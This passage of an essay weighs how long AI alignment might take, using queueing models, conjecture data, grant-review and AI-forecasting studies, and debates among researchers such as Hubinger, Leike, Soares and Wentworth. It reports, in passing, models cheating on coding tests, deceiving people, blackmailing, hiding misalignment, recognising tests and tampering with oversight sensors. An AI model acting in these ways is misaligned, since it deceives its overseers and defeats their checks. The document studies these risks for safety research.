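The result also depends heavily on the assumption that insights come one after another. If researchers could search for all of them at once without slowing down any of the searches, the total time would be the longest of the k waits instead of their sum. The mean total time would be 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) years, which is 4.6 years for five insights and 7.2 for twenty. Not knowing k would then account for 45% of the variance.

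The estimated rate may also be wrong. If the average wait is equally likely to be one year or three, five insights in sequence still take ten years on average, but the standard deviation rises from 4.5 years to 7.1, because an error in the rate shifts every expected wait in the same direction. The rate could also rise as more researchers join or AI tools improve. If a problem might have no solution, the average time to solve it is infinite, so it is better to forecast the chance of solving it by a given date.

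### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Records of how long hard problems stay unsolved go back unusually far in mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group estimated the share of conjectures still open after a given number of years, using a method that accounts for those not yet resolved. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. That means a 0.6% chance of resolution each year, or about 6% per decade.

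The arrival-rate model predicts exponentially distributed waiting times for problems that need a single insight. If most conjectures needed several insights in sequence, few would be resolved in their early years. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had resolved 60. An exponential distribution with a rate of 1% a year fitted reasonably well, but this only weakly supports the model. They had too little data to distinguish the exponential from three alternatives. They also found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. Most conjectures on such a list are therefore fairly recent, and they wrote that this growth "essentially hides the true distribution" of waiting times.

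The sample is also biased. Conjectures proved within a few years rarely become famous, so they are likely to be missing, which makes the typical wait look too long. Bergal notes that people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was eventually resolved, which would make the wait look too short.

Hisano and Sornette still offered a best guess for P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They gave a 41% chance that someone would settle it by 2024. Nobody did, which is little evidence against a 41% forecast, but the number itself looks doubtful. The computer scientist Stephen Cook framed the problem in 1971, 53 years before 2024, and a constant rate of 1% a year gives a 1 − e^(−0.53) ≈ 41% chance of a solution in that time. By 2012, however, 41 of those years had passed without one, so the same rate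 gave only a 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11% chance for the remaining 12. Hisano and Sornette wrote that they had also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, which would justify a figure above 11%, so the match with 41% could be a coincidence.

Bergal suggests that these times may be a useful starting point for theoretical problems in AI, insofar as they resemble mathematical ones. The 2022 Metaculus forecast for the control problem was equivalent to about 0.7% a year, which is within the range of the two conjecture studies, but that agreement is probably accidental. Theoretical problems in AI have only a limited resemblance to conjectures, because a conjecture has a fixed statement and a proof that others can check. Even in mathematics, past rates are now a poor guide, since AI has begun to resolve old problems, including one reportedly open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026).

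### The list of open problems keeps changing

In alignment research, work on one problem often changes what researchers think the other problems are, whereas a mathematical conjecture keeps the same wording until someone settles it. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described an example in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the company's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*.

In July 2024, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in working out how neural networks compute. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in by letting the concepts overlap, which is the main reason researchers use SAEs. He might then have mentioned the challenge of using understandable parts to make sense of a whole large model. Superposition in attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves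 information between words, would have been a distant third. By the time he wrote, he thought the field had made very significant progress on superposition, and he saw five more hurdles ahead.

Someone who had counted three problems in 2023 and considered one solved would have expected two to remain. The list grew because superposition had made it hard to investigate the problems behind it, not because the field had gone backwards. Olah also thought that the new hurdles did not necessarily block one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel. In the arrival-rate model, a longer list then adds much less delay. However, SAEs later did poorly against simple baselines, so the progress on superposition was less secure than it had seemed.

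Olah also learned from progress how large the remaining task might be. An SAE trained by Anthropic had found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that there were at least a hundred such places for each neighbourhood, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, or more than a billion. He thought it might be effectively impossible to find the rarest ones without a significant breakthrough.

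Priorities within the list changed too. One of the five hurdles was "interference weights". When features overlap inside a network, many of the connections that researchers calculate between them are by-products of the overlap and do nothing useful. A year later, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) said that these connections might be "the fundamental bottleneck" in explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to why it gave one particular answer. The obvious way to separate useful connections from by-products is to test every pair of features, but ten million features make 100 trillion pairs. The paper proposed approximations that need less computation, but Olah and colleagues had tried them only on very small artificial networks. They had been concerned about interference since about 2022, and it became more important as they came closer to needing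 a solution.

Another hurdle was "zooming out" to a model's large-scale structure. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. That seems like progress on this hurdle, but nobody knows how many more such findings are needed. These hurdles all belong to a single research direction with an unusually clear goal. A list of hurdles for alignment as a whole would be longer, and researchers would disagree about what belongs on it.

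### How hard is the problem?

Olah also drew a widely discussed chart of how hard alignment might be, on a scale from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum essay, roughly estimates how much work these levels represent.

| Problem | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | About 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
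| Apollo and the rocketry that led to it | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| Alignment and AI safety, so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

AI models produced most of these estimates, which sometimes differed widely. For alignment, one of Claude's ranges was 5,300–8,700 person-years and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000–26,000. The comparison is still useful because mathematicians have put far less work into P versus NP than engineers put into Apollo. The essay's author concludes that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on a paradigm shift, which money and extra staff cannot easily produce. A problem like Apollo could therefore need much more work than one like P versus NP and still be easier to forecast, because managers can divide most of the work into steps and count those that remain.

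The author guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. If the work so far amounts to about 10,000 person-years, the middle of the range, the total would be 50,000–100,000 person-years, which is more than steam-engine safety took and far less than Apollo. But estimating what share is done requires knowing how much remains, so this guess is no more reliable than a guess about k.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the same uncertainty with three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control systems broadly more capable than themselves, and so must not build them.

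Anthropic said that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign of a pessimistic scenario, and hoped that better ways of measuring safety would make such a failure convincing to others. It thinks the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, so evidence for optimism is harder to recognise. For example, suppose today's models would have a 90% chance of behaving well in an optimistic scenario and an 80% chance in a pessimistic one. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely and then saw good behaviour should raise the probability of the optimistic one from 50% to only about 53%. Anthropic therefore wants to assume that it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it is not.

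Two senior Anthropic researchers have since drawn different lessons from much the same evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing team, considers current models pretty well aligned. But Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that little evidence has ruled out a difficulty like Apollo's, although he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. At the start of 2024 he had estimated the chance that each of three processes would be a catastrophic problem:

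- 5–10% for training on text alone, if a large enough model developed harmful goals from it
- 10–15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally favours a misaligned "persona", or character, that the model has learned to imitate
- 20–25% for extensive reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company

Nearly two years of evidence clearly changed only the smallest of Hubinger's three estimates. By late 2025 he had lowered the estimate for training on text to 1–5%, because much larger models had still not become misaligned that way. He gave no new numbers for the other two. Developers had encountered misaligned personas, but only ones that were easy to detect, and had done little training on long-term tasks in the real world.

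His argument implies that he would learn most from models whose work people cannot check, and from the kind of long-term training that worries him. He hopes to get some of this evidence early from "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a known fault. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that the name refers to fruit flies and other species that biologists find easy to study.

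Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, is more optimistic. Early in 2025 he wrote an internal memo because he was worried that several models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests or deceiving people. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) admits that the memo "didn't age well". He was reassured mainly by automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot on these audits between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. The models could have scored better because they recognized that they were being tested, but when Anthropic removed a dataset that had caused much of this recognition in Claude Opus 4.5, the model became less aware of tests and also less misaligned.

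If audit scores worsened as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, Leike would presumably worry again. He agrees with Hubinger that nobody knows how to oversee superhuman models, and he reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, although his team worked on them for much of 2025. The two differ mainly in how much they infer from success with current models. Leike thinks people need only build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability, which could then work on the harder problem. Hubinger supports that plan but thinks people must also work on the hard parts themselves.

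One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that Hubinger infers too little from recent progress. The commenter wrote that several predictions of the classic argument for AI catastrophe had already failed, and that today's well-aligned models could monitor the next generation. The failed predictions are a good reason to trust the classic argument less, but they are weaker evidence that monitoring will keep working, which depends on whether each generation can recognise faults in a more capable successor.

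Knowing how hard alignment is would not be enough to forecast whether developers will succeed at it. Hubinger expects them to succeed if alignment is no harder than building the steam engine. The reply *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this, arguing that governments and AI developers do not yet take the risk of extinction seriously enough.

### New AI models change the problem

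A new generation of AI models can make alignment research easier by making proposed solutions testable, but it may also add new problems. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers could not properly test them before such models existed. It also expected some of the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human level.

Hubinger describes one way that greater capability could create new alignment problems. A language model can imitate many personas, including its own idea of how a superintelligent AI would behave. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so reinforcement learning favours simpler personas, such as fictional robots. If one of these is misaligned, it tends to misbehave in obvious ways, for example by blackmailing people. A more capable model can imitate a superintelligent AI better, so training may start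 to favour that persona, and a misaligned version of it could be much better at hiding its misalignment. If Hubinger is right, researchers could eliminate every misaligned persona they find in current models and still face a harder version of the problem later.

The arrival-rate model can include new problems. Let researchers solve problems at a rate of λ per year while new ones appear at random at a rate of μ. If λ is larger than μ, the time needed to clear k problems has

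mean = k / (λ − μ)

variance = k(λ + μ) / (λ − μ)³

If there are five problems and researchers solve one every two years on average (λ = 0.5), the mean time to solve them all is 10 years, provided no new problems appear. If a new problem appears every four years on average (μ = 0.25), the mean doubles to 20 years and the standard deviation more than triples, from 4.5 years to 15.5. If new problems appear as fast as researchers solve old ones, the mean is infinite. A forecast many years ahead therefore depends heavily on how many new problems future AI systems will bring.

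New technology can also remove problems or make them less important. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that most observers failed to predict the rise of large language models. One of them was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the oldest alignment organisations, which had not directed its research towards making such models safe. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, most alignment researchers had not begun to think specifically about aligning language models by mid-2022, and some of their earlier concerns turned out not to apply to these models. A forecaster who listed the open problems in 2021 would probably have included some of those concerns and left out the problem of AI models recognising when they are being tested.

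## Can experts or AI models tell in advance which ideas will work?

Nobody can reliably predict when alignment will be solved, but research leaders still have to decide which projects to start next month. To do that, they need to predict whether one idea will work, or whether it will work better than another. Researchers have tested such forecasts on behavioural experiments, replications, medical grants and machine learning projects. People and AI models often do better than chance, though the margin depends heavily on how much the tested ideas differ.

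### Experts predicting experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 treatments. Some treatments varied the pay for each unit of work and others relied on psychological motives. The experts' average forecast came close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel out. Experts with more citations, a higher rank or more experience of similar experiments were no more accurate than the rest.

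As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects more accurately than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. This is discouraging for anyone choosing between projects, who mostly needs the ranking.

Other forecasters have predicted whether published findings would replicate, that is, whether a new team repeating the study would get the same result. Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects in 2021, covering 103 findings from the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers traded on each outcome in a prediction market, and the market price favoured the correct outcome 73% of the time. About half of the findings replicated, so always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. A survey of the same researchers was almost as informative. But forecasting a replication is easier than judging a new idea, because the forecaster can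 see the original result and how strong the evidence for it was.

### Do grant reviewers pick the best projects?

Grant reviewers judge ideas before anyone has carried them out, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has kept records of their scores for decades. A panel gives each application a percentile, where lower is better, and the NIH mostly funds applications in that order. Two analyses of the same records seem to conflict on whether the scores predict which research will succeed.

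The earlier study covered 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even among applicants with similar track records. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* then kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained 0.78% of the variation in productivity. If one grant had more citations than the median and another had fewer, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. Among the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

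The two results are compatible, because a difference in averages can be real and still be nearly useless for judging a single case. In the full set of grants, the average was 291 citations and the standard deviation was 574. A drop of 15% is about 44 citations, so the correlation between scores and citations was roughly

44 / 574 ≈ 0.077, and 0.077² ≈ 0.006.

The scores explained less than 1% of the variation in the full set as well. Following them would help someone distributing thousands of grants, but would be of very little help in choosing between two good applications.

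Both analyses also covered only funded grants, because rejected projects have no comparable output to count, so neither can show how well reviewers distinguish good applications from bad ones. Citations, like paper counts, are also a doubtful measure of value.

### Do reviewers agree with one another?

Reviewers who disagree about an application cannot all be predicting its outcome well. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a close copy of the NIH process and found no agreement on quality (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*). University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* reports that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

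All 25 applications had already won funding, however, and Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed why this matters. They measured agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications:

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance in quality between applications, σ² is the variance between reviewers scoring the same application, and n is the number of reviewers whose scores the funder averages. If τ² is 1 and σ² is 2, the reliability is 0.33 for one reviewer and 0.60 for three. If the applications are closer in quality, so that τ² is only 0.1, the reliability drops to 0.05 for one reviewer and 0.13 for three, even though the reviewers disagree as much as before.

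In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. Their estimate fell to zero when they kept less than the top 69% of the applications. This somewhat exaggerates the effect of narrowing the range, because they ranked the applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Still, a narrow range of quality is a good explanation for much of what Pier and colleagues found.

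Funders usually have to choose among the top applications, where reviewers agree less. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and that reviewers' expertise made no difference.

Adding reviewers makes assessments of grant applications more reliable, but only slowly. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders and found a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application, depending on the funder. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge to agree more than general panel members, but the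 specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice more points to disagree on, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Disagreement is also not always a fault, since reviewers may agree because they all missed the same flaw.

### AI models choosing between two ideas

Predictions are convenient to test in machine learning because experiments often end in a score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to break its safety rules. The task was to predict which idea had scored better on more of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training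 data.

The trained system chose correctly in 77% of the pairs, whereas GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no special training did so in about 52%. The untrained models may have had some skill that their sensitivity to the order of the ideas concealed, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. The researchers asked about every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. A model that guessed independently each time would therefore have scored 25%.

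As a human baseline, 25 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) judged 45 pairs, with five researchers on each pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), while the AI system was right for 29 (64.4%). Even a composite of the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, reached only 60%.

The comparison rests on a difference of seven pairs, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgement, far less than a research leader would spend before committing a team for months. The result is decent evidence that quick expert opinion is a poor guide to which of two closely matched methods will do better, but much weaker evidence that AI models have better research judgement than people in general.

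Wen and colleagues then tested the system on 33 unpublished pairs, each a new idea and its baseline. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models with this kind of training matched or beat much larger ones without it. It covered only language processing and did not test whether such a model helps researchers choose better projects.

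### How ideas change when someone carries them out

Reviewers can also misjudge an idea because it reads well. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research ideas that expert reviewers had already scored on paper. Each idea came from either a human expert or an AI system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forty-three researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out a randomly assigned idea and writing a short paper about it. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

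| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution they scored lower on all four, although with only 43 projects this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, and that difference was statistically significant. A funder who relied on the first set of reviews would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better projects.

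Reviewers' scores before and after an idea was tried were only weakly correlated in most cases. The AI ideas that reviewers had found more exciting even tended to become less exciting once someone had tried them. The AI system that produced these ideas is old, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current models. Its finding about reviewers is more likely to still hold, because it concerns how people judge a proposal that has no results yet.

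### Newer models and more specific questions

By late 2026, researchers were asking AI models to predict how much an idea would change a score. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight old competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set task. They had AI models propose and carry out changes to a middling solution for each competition, which gave 269 ideas with known results. They asked five current models to predict the new score from the code and a description of the idea.

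The best of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had a squared correlation (R²) of 0.49 with the actual changes. Under simple statistical assumptions, picking the idea it ranked highest would achieve about √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea. The weakest model would achieve 36%. All five models underestimated large effects. Their accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another.

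The 82% probably overstates the models' skill. Bansal and colleagues wanted a wide spread of results, so in half of the cases they asked for changes that would worsen the score. Researchers do not normally propose ideas that they expect to fail, so a real shortlist would contain fewer obviously bad ones. A wide range of quality makes any judge look more skilful, just as the narrow range that grant reviewers see makes them look less skilful. The study also compared the models only with one another, not with people.

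Models predict better when they can see earlier results. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after reading about previous experiments in the same project. Current models had closed half the gap between the error from assuming that each score would equal the last one and the error that no forecaster could avoid. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 experiments in training and running language models. Giving a model lessons from past experiments raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of new experiments by 0.27, and this could help more than switching to another model or letting it reason for longer.

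Early results from the experiment itself are even better evidence. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) showed models the first 20% of several training runs and asked which would end best. Continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol chose led, on average, to a result very close to the best available. It also took 34–43% less training than a rule that continued the runs currently in the lead. A research leader who cannot tell which of five ideas is best may therefore learn more by starting all five on a small scale than by asking more people.

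### What can make predictions look too good

When a model is tested on past events, it can already know the outcome or find it through search. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o with an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023 seemed to know about a meeting that November, and that search engines return newer material despite date limits. Their examples concern world events, but the same leaks could affect research predictions. Wen and colleagues relied on a stated cutoff date and limited their search tool to papers from before it, but neither safeguard fully rules out leaks.

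The unpublished pairs were a much better safeguard against leakage, and accuracy on them was about 13 points lower than on the published ones. Leakage is one possible reason for the gap, but probably not the main one. The system did about as badly on the 45 published pairs that the human experts judged as on the unpublished pairs, which suggests that comparisons between language-processing methods are harder to predict.

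Published pairs may also be unusually easy to predict, because authors rarely write a paper about a new method that loses to the old one. So a predictor could do well by always choosing whichever idea seemed newer or more elaborate. Wen and colleagues found that their system did not depend on which idea was newer, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. They also had an AI model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts. Accuracy averaged 68.5% in pairs where a shortcut pointed to the wrong idea and 81.3% where it pointed to the right one. The system therefore had some skill beyond these shortcuts, though less than the 77% suggests.

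These checks cannot bring back the ideas that never reached publication. Suppose that only one in ten ideas works, and that a predictor recognises both good and bad ideas correctly 77% of the time. Out of 1,000 ideas it would approve 77 of the 100 good ones and 207 of the 900 bad ones, so

77 / (77 + 207) ≈ 27%

of the approved ideas would work. If its accuracy were 64%, the share would be 16%. Either is better than 10%, and worth having when experiments are expensive. But most of the approved projects would still fail, and the predictor would have turned away about a quarter to a third of the good ones.

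### What carries over to alignment research

Some alignment experiments closely resemble the ones in these studies, such as those that measure whether a new probe detects deception better than an old one, or whether a training method lowers the success rate of attacks. Alignment was one of the five topics on which Wen and colleagues compared their system with human experts, and six of the 43 projects in the study by Si and colleagues were about safety. Those samples are too small to show whether alignment results are easier or harder to predict than others, but there is no obvious reason why predictions of benchmark scores should fail on safety benchmarks.

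It is much harder to predict whether a benchmark result will matter for future systems. Suppose a new method has an 80% chance of beating its baseline and, if it does, a 10% chance of still working on far more capable models. The chance that it does both is 8%. Knowing for certain that the method will beat its baseline would raise this to only 10%. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether it will still work on far more capable models, which none of these studies tested.

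AI models may also be slow to learn that second kind of prediction. Wen and colleagues needed 6,000 pairs with known winners to train their system. The Kaggle competitions were old ones with public leaderboards, so the models may well have learned in training what usually works on such tasks. Nobody has thousands of alignment results labelled by whether they turned out to matter for more capable systems. A predictor trained on benchmark results instead would learn to favour methods that win on current benchmarks, including benchmarks that mostly measure general capability.

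Forecasts of alignment experiments are rare. One set is Casper's scored predictions about interpretability papers. Another comes from Betley and colleagues, who found in early 2025 that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising.

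That survey measured surprise instead of probability, and Betley and colleagues had already run the experiments. A single striking result, which they may have chosen to publish because it was striking, cannot show how often alignment researchers are wrong. It does suggest that choosing projects by predicted success could exclude valuable experiments. Reviewers who expected nothing to happen would probably have scored this one low, yet it revealed a way for models to become misaligned that few people had considered. Asking several researchers for probabilities before each experiment would take minutes, and after a few dozen experiments the results would show whether their predictions should count for much in deciding what to run.

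## Why might alignment research stall for years?

Alignment researchers could become good at predicting the results of their own experiments and still spend years without getting closer to solving the main problem. People disagree about whether the field is stalled in this way now. Proposed causes range from the nature of the work to what companies and funders reward.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

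Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes parallel work, which goes faster when more people join, from serial work, which has to wait for earlier insights. Observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, but developing a theory of how minds pursue goals is mostly serial. In the worst case, a generation of researchers has to grow up with a half-right theory before somebody can replace it.

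Soares illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 consist of five-year projects that people can carry out side by side. The other 100 consist of four 25-year projects, which can run at the same time as one another but cannot go any faster. If all researchers are equally productive and never idle, the time needed is:

| Researchers | Years to finish |
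|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |

In Soares's example, adding researchers beyond 40 doesn't finish the work any sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, the work can finish with a year to spare. But if some of the research also brings AGI forward by two years, the serial projects can't finish in time, even if everyone else completes all 900 years of parallel work. Soares uses the example to argue against people who justify speeding up AI by pointing to the alignment research it makes possible.

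Soares's evidence for long serial projects is historical. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reconstruction of algebraic geometry, without years of concentrated thought by one person. He chose these two famous cases himself, and Einstein had important help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Engineers, by contrast, often divide their work successfully. Soares's supporters answer that alignment is not yet well enough defined to be an engineering problem.

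Soares also observes that leading alignment researchers rarely speed one another up, because each follows a different intuition. If every approach needed exactly 30 years, starting more of them would not bring a solution any sooner. One reader replied that the time is probably random. If each approach had the same chance of succeeding every year and took 30 years on average, the first of ten independent approaches would succeed after an average of three years. The two views can be combined. If each approach needs at least 10 years plus a random period averaging 20, the average wait is 30 years with one approach, 12 with ten and 10.2 with a hundred. The first few added approaches shorten the wait most, and no number of them can bring it below 10 years.

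Nobody knows which numbers fit alignment. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied". He thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than these limits have, which is some evidence against Soares's view. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way. This would be useful, but it requires a well-defined problem, and Soares is mainly worried about problems that nobody has defined well.

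### Failures that researchers cannot see

Engineers usually improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The alignment theorist John Wentworth argued in 2022 that AI is most dangerous where this process breaks down. It breaks down if a serious failure first appears in a system too powerful to correct, or if people fix faults in a way that hides the remaining ones.

Wentworth gives the example of a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the money is to stop the software from reporting errors, so customers have as many problems as before while the manager sees fewer. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to people and so favours faults that people overlook. Leaded petrol, another of his examples, made engines run more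 smoothly, but no short laboratory test would have revealed the harm it did over decades of widespread use.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested was a mild example of a hidden problem, but Anthropic's researchers noticed it, so they had some feedback.

A critic objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing. Human feedback fixes some faults and hides others, and whether it is good enough depends on how hard alignment is. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible faults anyway, because customers complain about them. He thinks extra research on those faults matters only in the narrow range of difficulty where the companies' own efforts fall just short. Nobody has measured how wide that range is. His reply seems too confident about companies, since customers rarely see the faults that matter most to alignment researchers.

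*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response to Wentworth, considers starting with an AI that accepts correction in situations like those in its training, then carefully extending that behavior to new situations. Even this more hopeful essay says that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction is reckless and likely to fail.

Theorists have even less contact with the systems they want to understand than experimenters do, so weak feedback is not a reason to prefer theory. Theorists can spend years on good mathematics that turns out to be irrelevant to real AI.

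### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

Streetlighting in research means working on what is easy to study instead of what most needs solving. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, claims that most alignment researchers now streetlight, and explains this mainly by who stays in the field.

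In one thought experiment, a new researcher named Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to AI governance. Another new researcher, Bob, works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. After the same few months he has some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

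Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of the first group and 10% of the second leave the field. After three years, about 3 researchers remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. The share of researchers working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 8%, although nobody switched to an easier problem and no funder set out to discourage hard ones.

This explains why researchers would gather around easy problems, but, as Wentworth himself points out, it does not show that those are the wrong problems. He assumes that the field is mostly misdirected, writes that he is not trying to convince people who disagree, and refers them to earlier essays, including one by Soares. He also assumes that Alice was right to give up. A critic answered that nobody has shown either ELK or debate to be hopeless, and that people often stop at the first apparent obstacle.

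Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third researcher, Carol, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve ELK without trusting the sensors, has no idea where to begin, and returns to an easier problem. Afterwards she finds a justification for doing so, such as a simplifying assumption, the value of partial progress, or the hope that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth believes if someone argued her out of one justification, she would soon find another.

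This makes his account hard to test, because a researcher with good reasons for choosing an easier problem would look just like Carol. His evidence is mostly his own impression of other researchers, plus a workshop on a puzzle game where players reportedly kept adding assumptions and insisting that the puzzle was impossible without them. When one reader doubted that researchers really turn away like this, another replied that people had openly admitted to it five years earlier. These anecdotes suggest that some researchers do turn away, but they don't show how often it happens.

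Two later reviewers of the essay disagreed about its value. One found the description of streetlighting insightful but also defended curiosity-driven research. The other argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. That can be true. Suppose one problem is a hundred times as important as another, but a team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving the first and a 1 in 2 chance of solving the second. The expected value of working on the second is five times as high.

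The calculation assumes that a solution to the second problem is useful by itself. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* considers a project that needs both an easy part and a hard part. Work on the easy part is wasted if the hard part is impossible, though quick feedback makes it feel like progress. Starting with the easy part still makes sense if it helps with the hard part or shows whether the hard part is feasible. Bob can therefore best defend his work by naming something it would achieve even if nobody solves the harder problem, or by explaining how it would help solve that problem.

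### Do most research plans miss the central problem?

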